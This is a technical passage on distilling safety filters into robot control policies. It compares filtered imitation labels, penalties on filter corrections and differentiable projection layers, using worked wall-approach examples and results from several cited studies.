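Each label is the filter's output for some input action, which the designer has to choose. One option is to filter the policy's current action, which makes the label the nearest safe action to it. If the policy moves the robot towards the wall at 2 m/s and along it at 1 m/s, the label is 0.6 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. If that action is already safe, the label equals it and the loss is zero. The other option is to filter the output of a fixed reference controller, such as one that drives straight at the goal. If the goal is directly behind the wall, the label is 0.6 m/s towards the wall and zero along it, so imitation also removes the policy's safe sideways movement.

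Labels made by correcting the policy's own proposals change the policy least, but they contain no information about the task. A policy that never moves the robot satisfies them in every state, so training also needs a signal from a critic or from demonstrations. The labels also go out of date whenever the policy changes. Corrections in a replay buffer were computed for the proposals of older policies, and refreshing them requires a filter call for every state in every update.

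*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* proves that, for convex safe action sets, refreshing the labels keeps shrinking the safety violation as long as each step moves the actions roughly towards the set, while frozen labels can leave the policy outside the set when the network can't represent them exactly. For example, a network that can't distinguish h = 0.1 m from h = 0.3 m might output 2 m/s at both, where the filter's limits are 0.3 and 0.9 m/s. If those limits stay fixed as labels, the squared error is smallest at 0.6 m/s, so more training won't bring the speed below twice the limit at h = 0.1 m. If the labels are refreshed, the filter passes 0.6 m/s at h = 0.3 m, so the label there drops to 0.6 m/s and the average of the two labels falls to 0.45 m/s. Repeating this brings the speed down to 0.3 m/s, which is safe at both distances but only a third of the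 permitted speed at h = 0.3 m.

Labels from a reference controller stay fixed, so a designer can compute them once and reuse them. They also specify a complete behaviour, so a policy can learn from them without a reward. However, training only on these labels gives the policy no signal to outperform the filtered reference controller. Gadipudi and colleagues use a filtered reference controller to label near-collision states missing from the buffer. In their ablation with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained on these labels alone brought 93.2% of robots to their goals. Adding the reward-driven loss at the default setting barely changed this figure, but cutting the label weight to a fifth of its default raised it to 97.9%. Neither policy collided on that task.

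The same change was much less safe with sixteen robots than with three. The policy with the reduced label weight collided in 36.0% of sixteen-robot episodes, compared with 7.0% at the default weight and 1.3% at twice the default. Training on the reward helps the policy outperform the reference controller where there is plenty of training data, while the labels matter more in unfamiliar situations. A team that will always have three robots could therefore use a lower label weight than a team that may grow.

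The policies of Zhang and colleagues have the same limit. As the robots become more crowded, fewer of them reach their goals, because the simple controller behind the labels can't resolve deadlocks, where robots block one another. A competing reinforcement learning method kept nearly all its robots moving to their goals, but with more collisions.

The designer should filter the action before using it as a label, whichever controller supplies it. An earlier version of GCBF+ imitated the raw goal-seeking controller and relied on a separate loss for safety. The two losses conflicted near obstacles, so a low weight on imitation made the robots overcautious and a high one made them unsafe. With filtered labels, one action can satisfy both losses, and Zhang and colleagues found that the weight mattered much less.

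Sometimes the filter has no safe action to return. Zhang and colleagues, like Gadipudi and colleagues, allow violations at a penalty, so every state gets a label, though not always a safe one. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) instead discards samples for which the solver did not reach an optimal solution. That keeps bad labels out of the data, but it could also remove some of the most dangerous states. The student in that work is itself a filter, which takes a proposed action and camera images and returns a safe action. One recorded state can therefore supply many training examples, made by perturbing the proposed action and using the teacher to compute a new label each time. A standalone policy does not take a proposed action as input, so it gets only one target per state from a given reference controller.

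### Averages of safe actions

When several labels y go with the same observation, squared error splits into two parts:

E‖π − y‖² = ‖π − E[y]‖² + E‖y − E[y]‖²

The policy converges to the average label, or to a weighted average if the steps are weighted. If all the labels at a state are safe and the safe action set is convex, this average is also safe, because a convex set contains every average of its members. Under these conditions, advantage weights can change which safe action the policy learns at a fully observed state, but they can't make the target unsafe.

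However, an average of safe actions may not be useful. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, with 0.2 m left before its margin. Half the labels send the robot left at 1.5 m/s and half send it right at 1.5 m/s, all with a forward speed of 0.6 m/s. The barrier condition for a round obstacle limits only the speed towards it, so the set of safe actions is convex and includes the average, 0.6 m/s straight ahead. But a robot that averages the labels at every step slows to a crawl in front of the obstacle, as the filtered robot does at the wall.

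If the set of safe actions isn't convex, averaging them can cause a crash. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop but still be able to swerve, so that any steering angle of at least 10° to either side is safe. A filter that simulates ahead may accept both 20° left and 20° right. If the log contains equal numbers of each, a policy trained with squared error steers straight into the obstacle. Even if 60% of the labels are to the left, the average is only 4° left, and the car still crashes.

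The GCBF+ loss, as Zhang and colleagues write it, uses the distance to the label instead of its square. For a single steering angle, minimizing this loss gives the median label, which is 20° left in the 60–40 case and therefore safe. But with an even split, every angle between the two labels has the same loss, including straight ahead. If the labels were computed by correcting the policy's own proposed action, a policy that steers 4° left would move to the nearest safe angle, 10° left, and stay there.

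But no choice of loss fully removes the problem for a network whose output changes continuously with the state. If the network steers left at one position and right at another, it has to steer straight somewhere in between. It's better to have a teacher that goes around obstacles on a consistent side. Gadipudi and colleagues' reference controller always goes clockwise around an obstacle. They include this sideways motion to prevent deadlock, but it should also keep labels at neighbouring states consistent. When two robots meet head-on, the same rule sends each to its own left, so they pass. The robot takes a longer route whenever going anticlockwise would have been shorter, though the reward may be able to correct this.

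### When one observation covers several states

A convex set for each state is not enough if the policy can't distinguish the states. If a noisy sensor gives the same reading at h = 0.1 m and h = 0.3 m, the calculation with frozen labels applies again. Each label is safe at its own state, but their average of 0.6 m/s is unsafe at h = 0.1 m. A larger network would not help, because its input would still lack the missing information. The violation penalty of Gadipudi and colleagues helps because it counts only errors on the unsafe side. If the reading comes equally often from both distances, adding the penalty with its weight of 10 lowers the best output from 0.6 to 0.35 m/s.

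Some of this error is avoidable, because a camera image may show a person whom the network has not learned to notice. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* adds an extra output during training to encourage the image network to represent whether people are present, and discards that output at deployment. This can improve how the network uses an image, but it cannot recover anything the camera missed.

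In a team of robots, the missing information is often what a neighbour is about to do. The joint filter sees every robot's proposal and splits the correction between the two robots in a pair. A policy running on one robot has to predict its half without seeing the other proposal. Gadipudi and colleagues work out the resulting error for robots that set their velocity directly. Let r_i and r_j be the actions of robots i and j before filtering, let h be the pair's barrier value, and let n be the unit vector pointing from j to i. If this pair's constraint is the only active one and no action reaches its limit, the label for robot i is

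y_i = r_i − ½(αh + n·r_i − n·r_j) n

Everything in this formula except r_j may be known to robot i. The best possible prediction is therefore the average over what the neighbour might do, and every policy that sees only the observation o_i has an expected squared error of at least

¼ Var(n·r_j | o_i)

The factor of ¼ comes from squaring the ½ in the label. For example, with h = 0.2 m and α = 3 per second, the filter allows the robots to approach each other at a combined speed of 0.6 m/s. Robot i proposes moving at 2 m/s towards its neighbour, which is equally likely to propose moving at 2 m/s towards robot i or standing still.

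| Neighbour's proposal | Label for robot i | Label for the neighbour | Total approach speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s towards robot i | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Stand still | 1.3 m/s | backs away at 0.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

The neighbour's proposals have a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is at least 0.25. The best prediction is 0.8 m/s, which is off by 0.5 m/s in both cases. It is also unsafe, because if both robots propose 2 m/s and each follows this prediction, they approach each other at 1.6 m/s, almost three times the limit.

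More informative observations reduce the variance. The robots of Gadipudi and colleagues observe a neighbour's last action or its relative velocity, which partly indicates what it will do next, but they don't know its goal. Exchanging proposals would remove the uncertainty but bring back the communication that distillation was meant to avoid.

A robot does not have to match the label to be safe. It can satisfy half of the constraint itself by approaching its neighbour at no more than αh/2, which is 0.3 m/s here. If both robots do so, their combined approach speed cannot exceed 0.6 m/s, and neither has to predict the other's motion. This is slower than necessary when the neighbour stands still. Gadipudi and colleagues include a version of this split in their violation penalty, which can therefore push a policy towards safety even where the labels are unpredictable. In an audit with five robots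 and four obstacles, their locally sensing policies missed the joint labels by 0.49 m/s (root mean square) on the labelled states but violated the filter's constraints by only 0.05 m/s. A high imitation loss in a team is therefore weak evidence of danger until the designer has checked how much of the error is in the unsafe direction.

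## Penalising the gap between the proposed and the corrected action

Imitation gives the policy a target action. A penalty on the gap instead grows with the distance the filter has to move an unsafe proposal, so a critic can assign different values to proposals that lead to the same corrected action. The designer has to choose where in the algorithm to apply the penalty and its weight, w.

### Three places for the penalty

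The usual choice is to subtract the penalty from the reward:

r − w‖u − v‖²

Here u is the proposed action and v is the corrected one. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Markgraf and colleagues write the resulting critic as q(x, u) − q_pen(x, u), where q_pen is the expected discounted sum of this penalty and all later ones. A proposal therefore loses value if it is unsafe or if it leads to states where the policy tends to propose unsafe actions.

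A fixed penalty for every correction would be simpler, but it would penalise proposals of 0.7 and 2 m/s at h = 0.2 m equally, and the critic's output would still be flat beyond the boundary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty based on the squared gap. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties that grew with the gap often beat constant ones.

A per-sample loss leaves the reward alone and adds the penalty to the policy's own loss:

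−q(x, v) + w‖π(x) − v‖²

Here v is the filter's output for the policy's current action π(x). The second term is the imitation loss, with the filter's corrections of the policy's own proposals as labels, so each update needs new filter calls. For a stochastic policy, Markgraf and colleagues apply this term to the mean of the action distribution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term of this kind, called an anticipation loss, to PPO. Its filter relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the corrected action moves away from the proposal, so keeping the gap small also improves the filter's accuracy.

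That method passes the gradient of the loss through the filter. If the filter returns the nearest point of a fixed convex set, the penalty term's derivative with respect to the action is 2w(π(x) − v) whether or not the gradient passes through the filter.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate penalty critic as a third option. It takes the proposal as input and learns q_pen from the target

w‖u − v‖² + γ q_pen(x′, u′)

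where u′ is the policy's proposal at the next state. The policy then maximises q(x, v) − q_pen(x, u). They designed this for policies that have the filter as their final layer. The task critic of such a policy receives only corrected actions, so a penalty in its reward could not produce a slope that pulls the proposal back towards the safe set. For algorithms such as A2C, whose critic estimates only V(x), the penalty critic and the reward penalty are equivalent.

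### Why the per-sample loss stops at the boundary

Take again the robot at h = 0.2 m whose target is 1.5 cm ahead, so that the best speed for this step is 0.3 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the per-sample loss pulls the proposal down towards the filter's limit of 0.6 m/s, but like the imitation loss it has no slope left there. The task critic can't help, because its gradient through the filter is zero above the limit. The robot ends up at twice the best speed. (In a real network, updates at other states may happen to push the proposal over the edge, and from there the task critic can take it to 0.3 m/s.)

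Predicted future penalties can move an action further inside the safe set. For example, suppose a policy proposes 1 m/s everywhere and the robot is at h = 0.35 m, where the limit is 1.05 m/s. The proposal is safe, so the per-sample loss is zero. But the step takes the robot to h = 0.3 m, where the limit is 0.9 m/s and the same proposal has a gap of 0.1 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would instead have reached h = 0.325 m, where the 1 m/s proposal has a gap of 0.025 m/s and the penalty is sixteen times smaller. The reward penalty and the penalty critic both account for these later penalties, so they push the policy towards a lower speed at h = 0.35 m even though 1 m/s is safe there.

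This inward push lasts only while the policy keeps making mistakes at later steps. Once the policy proposes at most 0.9 m/s at h = 0.3 m, the next penalty is zero whichever safe speed it chose before, and the push disappears. So these two forms don't create a lasting safety margin either, unless random exploration keeps producing unsafe proposals near the boundary.

### Results on four control tasks

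Markgraf and colleagues compared the three forms with TD3 on their pendulum, quadrotor, obstacle and building-energy tasks, using weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the mean return at the best weight for each, with the filter on. Brackets show how often the filter intervened per episode at that weight.

| Task | No penalty | Reward penalty | Per-sample loss | Penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
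| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

The "no penalty" column gives results with the filter treated as part of the environment, as it is for the reward penalty. The per-sample loss and the penalty critic were used with the filter as part of the policy. Without a penalty, the returns in that setup were −10.5, −66.3, −51.3 and −26.5, and both methods improved on them in all four tasks.

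Training with the penalty critic gave higher reward than training with the per-sample loss on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, but lower reward on the obstacle task. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best action lies. A pendulum or quadrotor that is balancing well is far from its safety limits, so the best action is inside the safe set, but the per-sample loss moves the policy only as far as the set's boundary. The shortest path around an obstacle runs along the boundary, and the per-sample loss moves the policy there more efficiently than the penalty critic does.

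If the filter will be removed, the number of interventions probably matters more than the return. On the pendulum, the penalty critic had the highest return but also the most interventions, while the reward penalty needed almost none. The reward penalty also had the fewest interventions on the quadrotor and in the building. On the obstacle task, no method got below about 39 interventions at any weight. The count is a rough measure, since a correction of 0.01 m/s counts the same as one of 1.4 m/s, but it does show that a policy can get a good return with the filter on while proposing many unsafe actions.

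### Why any positive weight should be enough

In theory, the penalty weight shouldn't matter much. For any policy that sometimes makes unsafe proposals, there is another that proposes whatever the filter would have returned. The filter passes this second policy's proposals unchanged, so both policies send the robot along the same path and receive the same task reward. Only the first policy incurs penalties, so it can't be optimal under any positive weight, however small.

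At the wall, if the reward is the distance covered in centimetres, proposing 0.6 m/s and proposing 2 m/s both earn 3. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 subtracts about 0.002 from the reward for proposing 2 m/s and nothing from the reward for proposing 0.6 m/s. The best return with the penalty is the same as the best return with the filter alone.

The argument covers only the states that the optimal policy visits, because penalties elsewhere don't affect its return. Without disturbances, this is enough, because a policy that needs no corrections behaves the same with the filter off.

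Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use a short version of this argument to motivate the penalty. They add that the weight does affect the controller in practice, and their experiment shows that the effect can be large. They also note that nothing guarantees that the policy training actually produces will propose safe actions.

### A weight sweep on a simulated drone

The experiments used PPO to train policies to fly a quadrotor along a figure of eight in five seconds, with a reward of at most one point for each of the 250 control steps. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraints. All the policies trained with the safety filter active, with five training runs for each penalty weight. The tests used 100 starting states.

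| Weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The drone would earn a return of 11.2 by tracking perfectly for about 0.2 seconds and scoring nothing afterwards. The returns measured with the filter on don't show this failure. The weight of 1 even had the highest filtered return, so a designer who tuned the weight with the filter on would have picked a policy that could barely fly without it. The same could easily happen on hardware. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a real drone with the filter on, a weight of 1 again scored highest, with 316 out of 375 points against 306 for a weight of 10.

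At a weight of 10, the average return without the filter recovers completely, but its spread is more than three times as large as with the filter, which suggests that some flights still went badly. At a weight of 100, the spread is much smaller, but the average return is about 4% lower.

Every policy still violated the constraints once the filter was off, although higher weights led to fewer violations. During training, the filter had allowed violations in about 0.2% of steps because its constraints were softened to keep the optimisation solvable. This seems unlikely to be the main reason the policies violated constraints without the filter, since no violations occurred in tests with it on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place even when training penalises corrections.

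A high return without the filter is also weak evidence of safety on this task. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222 without a filter, more than any policy in the table, but broke the constraints in 83% of training steps.

### Why practice differs from the argument

Exploration noise is one reason. PPO draws its actions from a distribution, so it can't propose exactly 0.6 m/s every time. Suppose it draws speeds at h = 0.2 m from a normal distribution, and consider a single step whose reward is the distance in centimetres minus the weighted squared gap. The best mean satisfies

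5 · P(u < 0.6) = 2w · E[max(u − 0.6, 0)]

The left side is the distance gained by raising the mean slightly, and the right side is the extra penalty. Solving for the mean gives these speeds in m/s:

| Weight | No noise | Standard deviation 0.1 m/s | Standard deviation 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.05 |

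Without noise, every weight gives the safe limit, as the argument predicts. With a lot of noise and a low weight, the policy still does better by aiming well above the limit, as it would with no penalty at all. If the engineer then removes the filter and deploys the mean action, the robot drives at 1.50 m/s. With a lot of noise and a weight of 100, the best policy backs away from the wall, because that is the only way to keep most draws below 0.6 m/s. (The drone study used the same four weights, but its rewards and actions have different units, so only the pattern carries over.)

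PPO can learn to reduce its noise, and the penalty rewards it for doing so. But even at a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the three lower weights leave the mean above the limit.

The other reason is that the argument compares a policy with its perfectly corrected version, but training never finds the exact optimum. A squared penalty also has almost no slope near the boundary. With a weight of 1, a proposal of 0.65 m/s loses only 0.0025 out of a reward of 3, which ordinary critic errors can easily hide. A low weight may therefore remove the large gaps quickly but leave the small ones for a very long time.

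*FAITH* gives a related reason for leaving safety out of the task reward, which is that optimising one policy for both return and safety pulls its updates in competing directions. The two objectives don't conflict at the exact optimum, but the table shows that they do as soon as the policy is noisy. Keeping the filter at deployment avoids the conflict, but a policy that will run alone has to learn safety during training.

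### Ending the episode at the first correction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) quantifies the effect of imperfect training. In its method, SAILR, a backup policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of an accident from the proposed action exceeds that from the backup policy's own action by more than a threshold. The backup policy then steers the real system to safety, while the learner's episode ends with a penalty p and no further reward.

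At the wall, a proposal of 2 m/s would no longer lead to the same outcome as 0.6 m/s, because with the faster proposal the robot would incur the penalty p and lose all the reward it could still have earned. The recorded data are also correct for the unfiltered robot, because the filter changes nothing before its first intervention.

Wagener and colleagues prove that for any p above zero, an optimal policy in this modified problem never triggers an intervention. For a policy whose return is within ε of the optimum, they prove that

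accident risk alone ≤ accident risk with the backup + ε/p

where the risk is a discounted probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This is a guarantee for the policy deployed by itself, and it shows why the weight matters in practice: a larger penalty leaves less room for an almost-optimal policy to be unsafe.

However, the bound is only useful if the policy is very close to optimal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the return is at most 100. A policy that falls one point short of the optimum has ε = 1, and with the main theorem's penalty of 1, the bound allows the extra risk to be as high as 100%. A penalty of 100 would lower this to 1%, if training could still get within one point of the optimum.

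A larger penalty can also cost performance. Compared with any other policy, the learned one may fall short in task return by up to

(p + 1/(1 − γ)) · P + ε

where P is the (discounted) probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. If the best policy for the task never triggers one, the first term vanishes and the penalty is free. If the filter is so cautious that the best policy would often trigger it, both the filter and the penalty limit what the learner can achieve.

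All of this requires that every state has at least one action the filter would accept. Otherwise the learner may reach a dead end where every action is penalised, and the reward it collects on the way there can outweigh the penalty. A robot with momentum could reach such a dead end at the wall if its filter only checked for a collision in the next time step, because the filter would not intervene until it was too late to brake.

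Something like this seems to have happened in Wagener and colleagues' experiments with a simulated two-legged runner, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but policies trained with it were consistently unsafe when deployed alone. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe alone. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably left some states without an acceptable action. Zero violations during training therefore don't show that a policy will be safe without the filter.

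### CBF-RL's two-part penalty

Yang and colleagues keep the episode running and use a penalty with two parts. With a and b from the barrier condition a·u ≥ b, they add to the reward

w · [min(a·u − b, 0) + exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²) − 1]

The first part is the amount by which the proposal violates the constraint, as a negative number. The second falls from 0 towards −1 as the gap grows. Both are zero for safe proposals. In their navigation task, w is 100 and σ is 0.5. At the wall, with h = 0.2 m, these settings give:

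| Proposed speed | Constraint part | Gap part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m/s | −10.0 | −3.9 | −13.9 |
| 1 m/s | −40.0 | −47.3 | −87.3 |
| 2 m/s | −140.0 | −100.0 | −240.0 |

The constraint part has the same slope however small the violation is, which fixes the main weakness of the squared gap. It deducts about 1 point for a proposal of 0.61 m/s, whereas a squared penalty with the same weight would deduct 0.01. The gap part is steepest at gaps of around 0.35 m/s and nearly flat at very small and very large gaps. Yang and colleagues value the gap part for being bounded, since very large penalties can destabilise training. However, the total penalty is unbounded because the constraint part keeps growing with the violation.

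The penalty is large compared with the rest of the reward. Progress towards the goal earns up to 20 points per step at full speed. If 2 m/s is full speed, the robot at the wall earns 6 points for driving at 0.6 m/s and loses 240 for proposing 2 m/s. A collision subtracts only 1 point, apart from any reward the robot misses afterwards.

In the full method, called dual training, the filter also corrects each action before the simulated robot executes it. To separate the effects of the penalty and the correction, an experiment compared four policies trained with PPO in 4,096 parallel simulations. Each policy had to steer a point robot to a goal in a walled square with obstacles, and was tested in 1,000 random environments.

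| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty to filtered training raised the success rate without the filter by 54 percentage points. Adding the filter to penalised training raised it by only 0.8 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.2 points for a difference between two rates measured on 1,000 environments. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all of the success without the filter in this experiment.

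The filter may help more when the robot's motion is unpredictable. Yang and colleagues also trained and tested with random velocity disturbances whose standard deviation was 20% of the maximum speed. Without the filter, the success rate was then 91.7% for dual training and 87.6% for penalty-only training. That difference is too large to be sampling error, but it could still come from chance variation between training runs, because they give only one success rate per method.

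The penalty-only policy also had an advantage that isn't available on hardware, which was that it experienced collisions and the states just before them. Its training used the filter to compute the penalty but executed the raw proposals. Dual training avoided those collisions and still did at least as well, which is a good argument for using it wherever collisions do damage. In simulation, where they are harmless, the argument for filtering is weaker and is mostly that the filtered policies converged faster.

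Even with both ingredients, removing the filter lowered success from 99.0% to 92.7%, so the policy still relied on the filter in about one environment in sixteen.

### Weights that are too high

With a low penalty weight, the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, but a high weight can stop it from doing its task, because a robot that never moves never needs a correction. Counting corrections alone doesn't reveal this loss of performance. In the pendulum runs of Markgraf and colleagues, TD3 with a reward weight of 2 needed no interventions, but its return dropped from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building runs, a weight of 1 also removed every intervention and lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

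Raising the weight can increase the number of corrections. On the obstacle task, A2C with no penalty averaged 57 interventions per episode and a return of −19.5. With a reward weight of 1, it had 100 interventions in every episode and a return of −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble on this task to having to balance safety against performance when an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal. The policies may have ended up stuck at the boundary, but the returns and intervention counts alone aren't enough to confirm that.

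No single weight works across tasks, because the right value depends on the units of both the reward and the action. If the designer rescales the speed so that 2 m/s becomes 1, every squared gap shrinks by a factor of four and the same weight has a quarter of the effect. A sensible starting weight is one at which the penalty for a typical unsafe proposal exceeds the task reward for one step. The designer can then try values a factor of ten apart in both directions. The drone results show that the designer should compare these weights in simulation with the filter off. The comparison should include the unpenalised task return, to detect a policy that has become safe by no longer attempting the task.

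The per-sample loss is less sensitive to the weight on some tasks, probably because it is zero for safe actions and doesn't change the critic's targets, so it doesn't train the policy to avoid whole regions. On the pendulum, TD3's return stayed between −8.1 and −8.8 across the four weights with the per-sample loss, but ranged from −13.2 to −45.5 with the reward penalty. On the obstacle task, however, A2C did worse with the per-sample loss at every weight than with no penalty, and its return fell from −24.8 at the lowest weight to −40.7 at the highest.

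## Passing gradients through a projection or barrier layer

Imitation and gap penalties use only the action the filter returns. A designer can also use the filter's derivative by making the filter the last layer of the policy network and passing the critic's gradient back through it. *CG4AI* (2026), a paper on training networks under constraints, traces such layers to OptNet and the CVXPYlayers software. In OptNet, Amos and Kolter embedded a quadratic programme in a neural network. CVXPYlayers handles a wider class of convex problems.

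A projection or barrier layer keeps every executed action safe during training, and the network and layer together often make a good controller. But the layer blocks the gradient in the direction that would make an unsafe proposal safe, so the network can keep proposing unsafe actions.

### How a quadratic programme becomes a layer

In the forward pass, a solver finds the corrected action v for the proposal u. The backward pass needs the Jacobian of v with respect to u, which is the matrix of derivatives that describes how v moves when u changes slightly. Software could record every solver iteration and differentiate each one, but the memory needed would grow with the number of iterations. Implicit differentiation needs only the equations that hold at the solution. When the constraint a·v ≥ b is active, these are

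v − u − μa = 0

a·v = b

where the multiplier μ is the distance, in units of a, that the constraint pushes v away from u. (They are part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions for an optimum.) If the proposal changes by a small amount du, then v and μ must change so that both equations still hold. At a given state a and b are fixed, so

dv − du − a dμ = 0

a·dv = 0

Taking the dot product of the first equation with a gives dμ = −(a·du)/‖a‖². Substituting this back gives

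dv = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) du

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. It removes the part of du that points along a and keeps the rest. When the filter passes u unchanged, the Jacobian is I.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the general form,

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ

The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions that leave every active constraint unchanged. H is I plus a term for the curvature of the constraints, so M is NNᵀ when the constraints are flat. When they are curved, M also shrinks the gradient in the directions it keeps. For example, if a robot's total speed may not exceed 2 m/s and the policy proposes 4 m/s, the layer halves the speed, and M halves any gradient at right angles to the motion.

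For large problems, software never builds the Jacobian. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, in which the backward pass solves one linear system whose right-hand side is the gradient with respect to v. A matrix product then gives the gradient with respect to the inputs. With a single constraint and a critic gradient g, this gradient is g − a(a·g)/‖a‖².

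### The gradient beside a wall

Let the robot at h = 0.2 m choose two speeds, one towards the wall and one along it. The wall's constraint has a = (−1, 0) and b = −0.6, so the Jacobian is

[0 0]

[0 1]

Suppose the policy proposes moving at 2 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, while the best action is 0.3 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it. Let the critic's value for an action be minus its squared distance from the best action.

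| | Towards the wall | Along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Executed action | 0.6 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Best action | 0.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Critic's gradient at the executed action | −0.6 | −1 |
| Gradient that reaches the network | 0 | −1 |

The critic's gradient correctly points toward a lower speed in both directions, but only its sideways component passes through the layer. Training therefore reduces the proposed sideways speed to 0.5 m/s but leaves the proposed speed in the other direction at 2 m/s.

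*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) calls this the zero-gradient problem and compares it to a ReLU, a common network unit that outputs zero and passes no gradient back when its input is negative. A ReLU is the same operation as projecting a single number onto the non-negative numbers.

The missing component can be hard to spot in a training log. If the wall runs diagonally, with a proportional to (−1, −1), the Jacobian is

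[ ½ −½]

[−½  ½]

Both speeds then receive a gradient, but the two gradients are always equal and opposite, so the speed towards the wall still doesn't change. The dot product of the gradient with a is therefore a more useful diagnostic than the gradient of each motor command.

How much this matters depends on how many directions remain. A robot with twenty joints and one active constraint loses one of its twenty directions. At a corner of the safe action set, two constraints are active and the planar robot loses both of its directions. Markgraf and colleagues show a policy that gets stuck at such a corner in a simulated navigation task and never reaches the best safe action.

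### What happens when the layer comes off

If the best safe speed towards the wall is the limit of 0.6 m/s, a network that proposes 2 m/s can be optimal with the layer in place, as it can with a filter in the environment. No gradient then lowers the proposal, so the network still proposes 2 m/s when the layer is removed.

Training on steps away from the wall can make the problem worse by raising the proposal near it. This can also happen in imitation, but here the gradient through the layer does not bring the proposal back down.

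The raw output can remain unsafe after training. When Markgraf and colleagues trained policies with TD3 through an unmodified layer, the layer still intervened 199.7 times per episode on the quadrotor and 23.0 times in the building after training. The standard deviations were only 0.6 and 0.1, which suggests that the raw action was unsafe at practically every step.

A layer alone is therefore a way to train a filtered policy, and distillation needs something more.

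### Early designs and trainable barriers

Pham and colleagues introduced OptLayer in 2018 to keep a robot's actions within physical limits. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the original method took one gradient step on the unsafe action, with a penalty, and then another on the safe action, rather than relying on the layer's gradient alone. Also in 2018, Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer that uses a linear model of how the action affects each constraint. If at most one constraint is active, the correction has the closed form used throughout this example, so the layer needs no solver.

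BarrierNet, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the barrier condition trainable. This recovers a useful gradient, but the gradient goes to the barrier parameter α instead of the proposed speed. When the limit is active, the executed speed is αh, so its derivative with respect to α is h. If h = 0.2 m and the best speed is 0.3 m/s, training can lower α from 3 to 1.5 per second, which slows the robot to 0.3 m/s even though the network still proposes 2 m/s. This is a drawback for distillation because the slowdown is learned in the safety filter, which the engineer plans to remove.

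In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) use trainable barriers to keep filtered robots from getting stuck at an obstacle's edge, where the goal-seeking controller and the filter can cancel out. They train the controller, α and the weights that define the "nearest" action together by differentiating simulated trajectories. In a test with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three resting points that trapped nearby robots. After training, every remaining resting point away from the goal was unstable, and all the sampled trajectories reached the goal. The filter stayed in place throughout, so the results are evidence only about the controller and filter together.

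### Getting the policy gradient right

Gros and colleagues ask what gradient makes the combined policy optimal. For a policy that outputs one action per state, the answer is the average of

∇π(x) · M(x) · ∇A(x, v)

where the first gradient is with respect to the network's parameters and the last with respect to the executed action v. A, as before, is the advantage. Leaving out M generally biases the update.

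The biased update can be more useful for distillation than the correct one, but only by luck. In the table above, leaving out M would send −0.6 to the network and lower the proposal from 2 m/s until it reached 0.3 m/s. If the target were far beyond the margin, doing the same would raise the proposal to the robot's maximum speed.

With a stochastic policy, they show that the on-policy update described earlier, A · ∇ log π(u | x), is already correct if it uses the density of the proposed action and the advantage of the corrected one. To prove this, they replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The density of each resulting action is π at the original proposal times a factor that accounts for how the mapping stretches space. That factor doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the logarithm. The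 formula stays the same as the approximation approaches the exact projection. It also holds for predictive filters if any extra cost in the filter's plan doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

This gradient never uses the layer's Jacobian, so it has no zero-gradient problem in the strict sense. But because of action aliasing, it still does not push the policy toward proposing safe actions.

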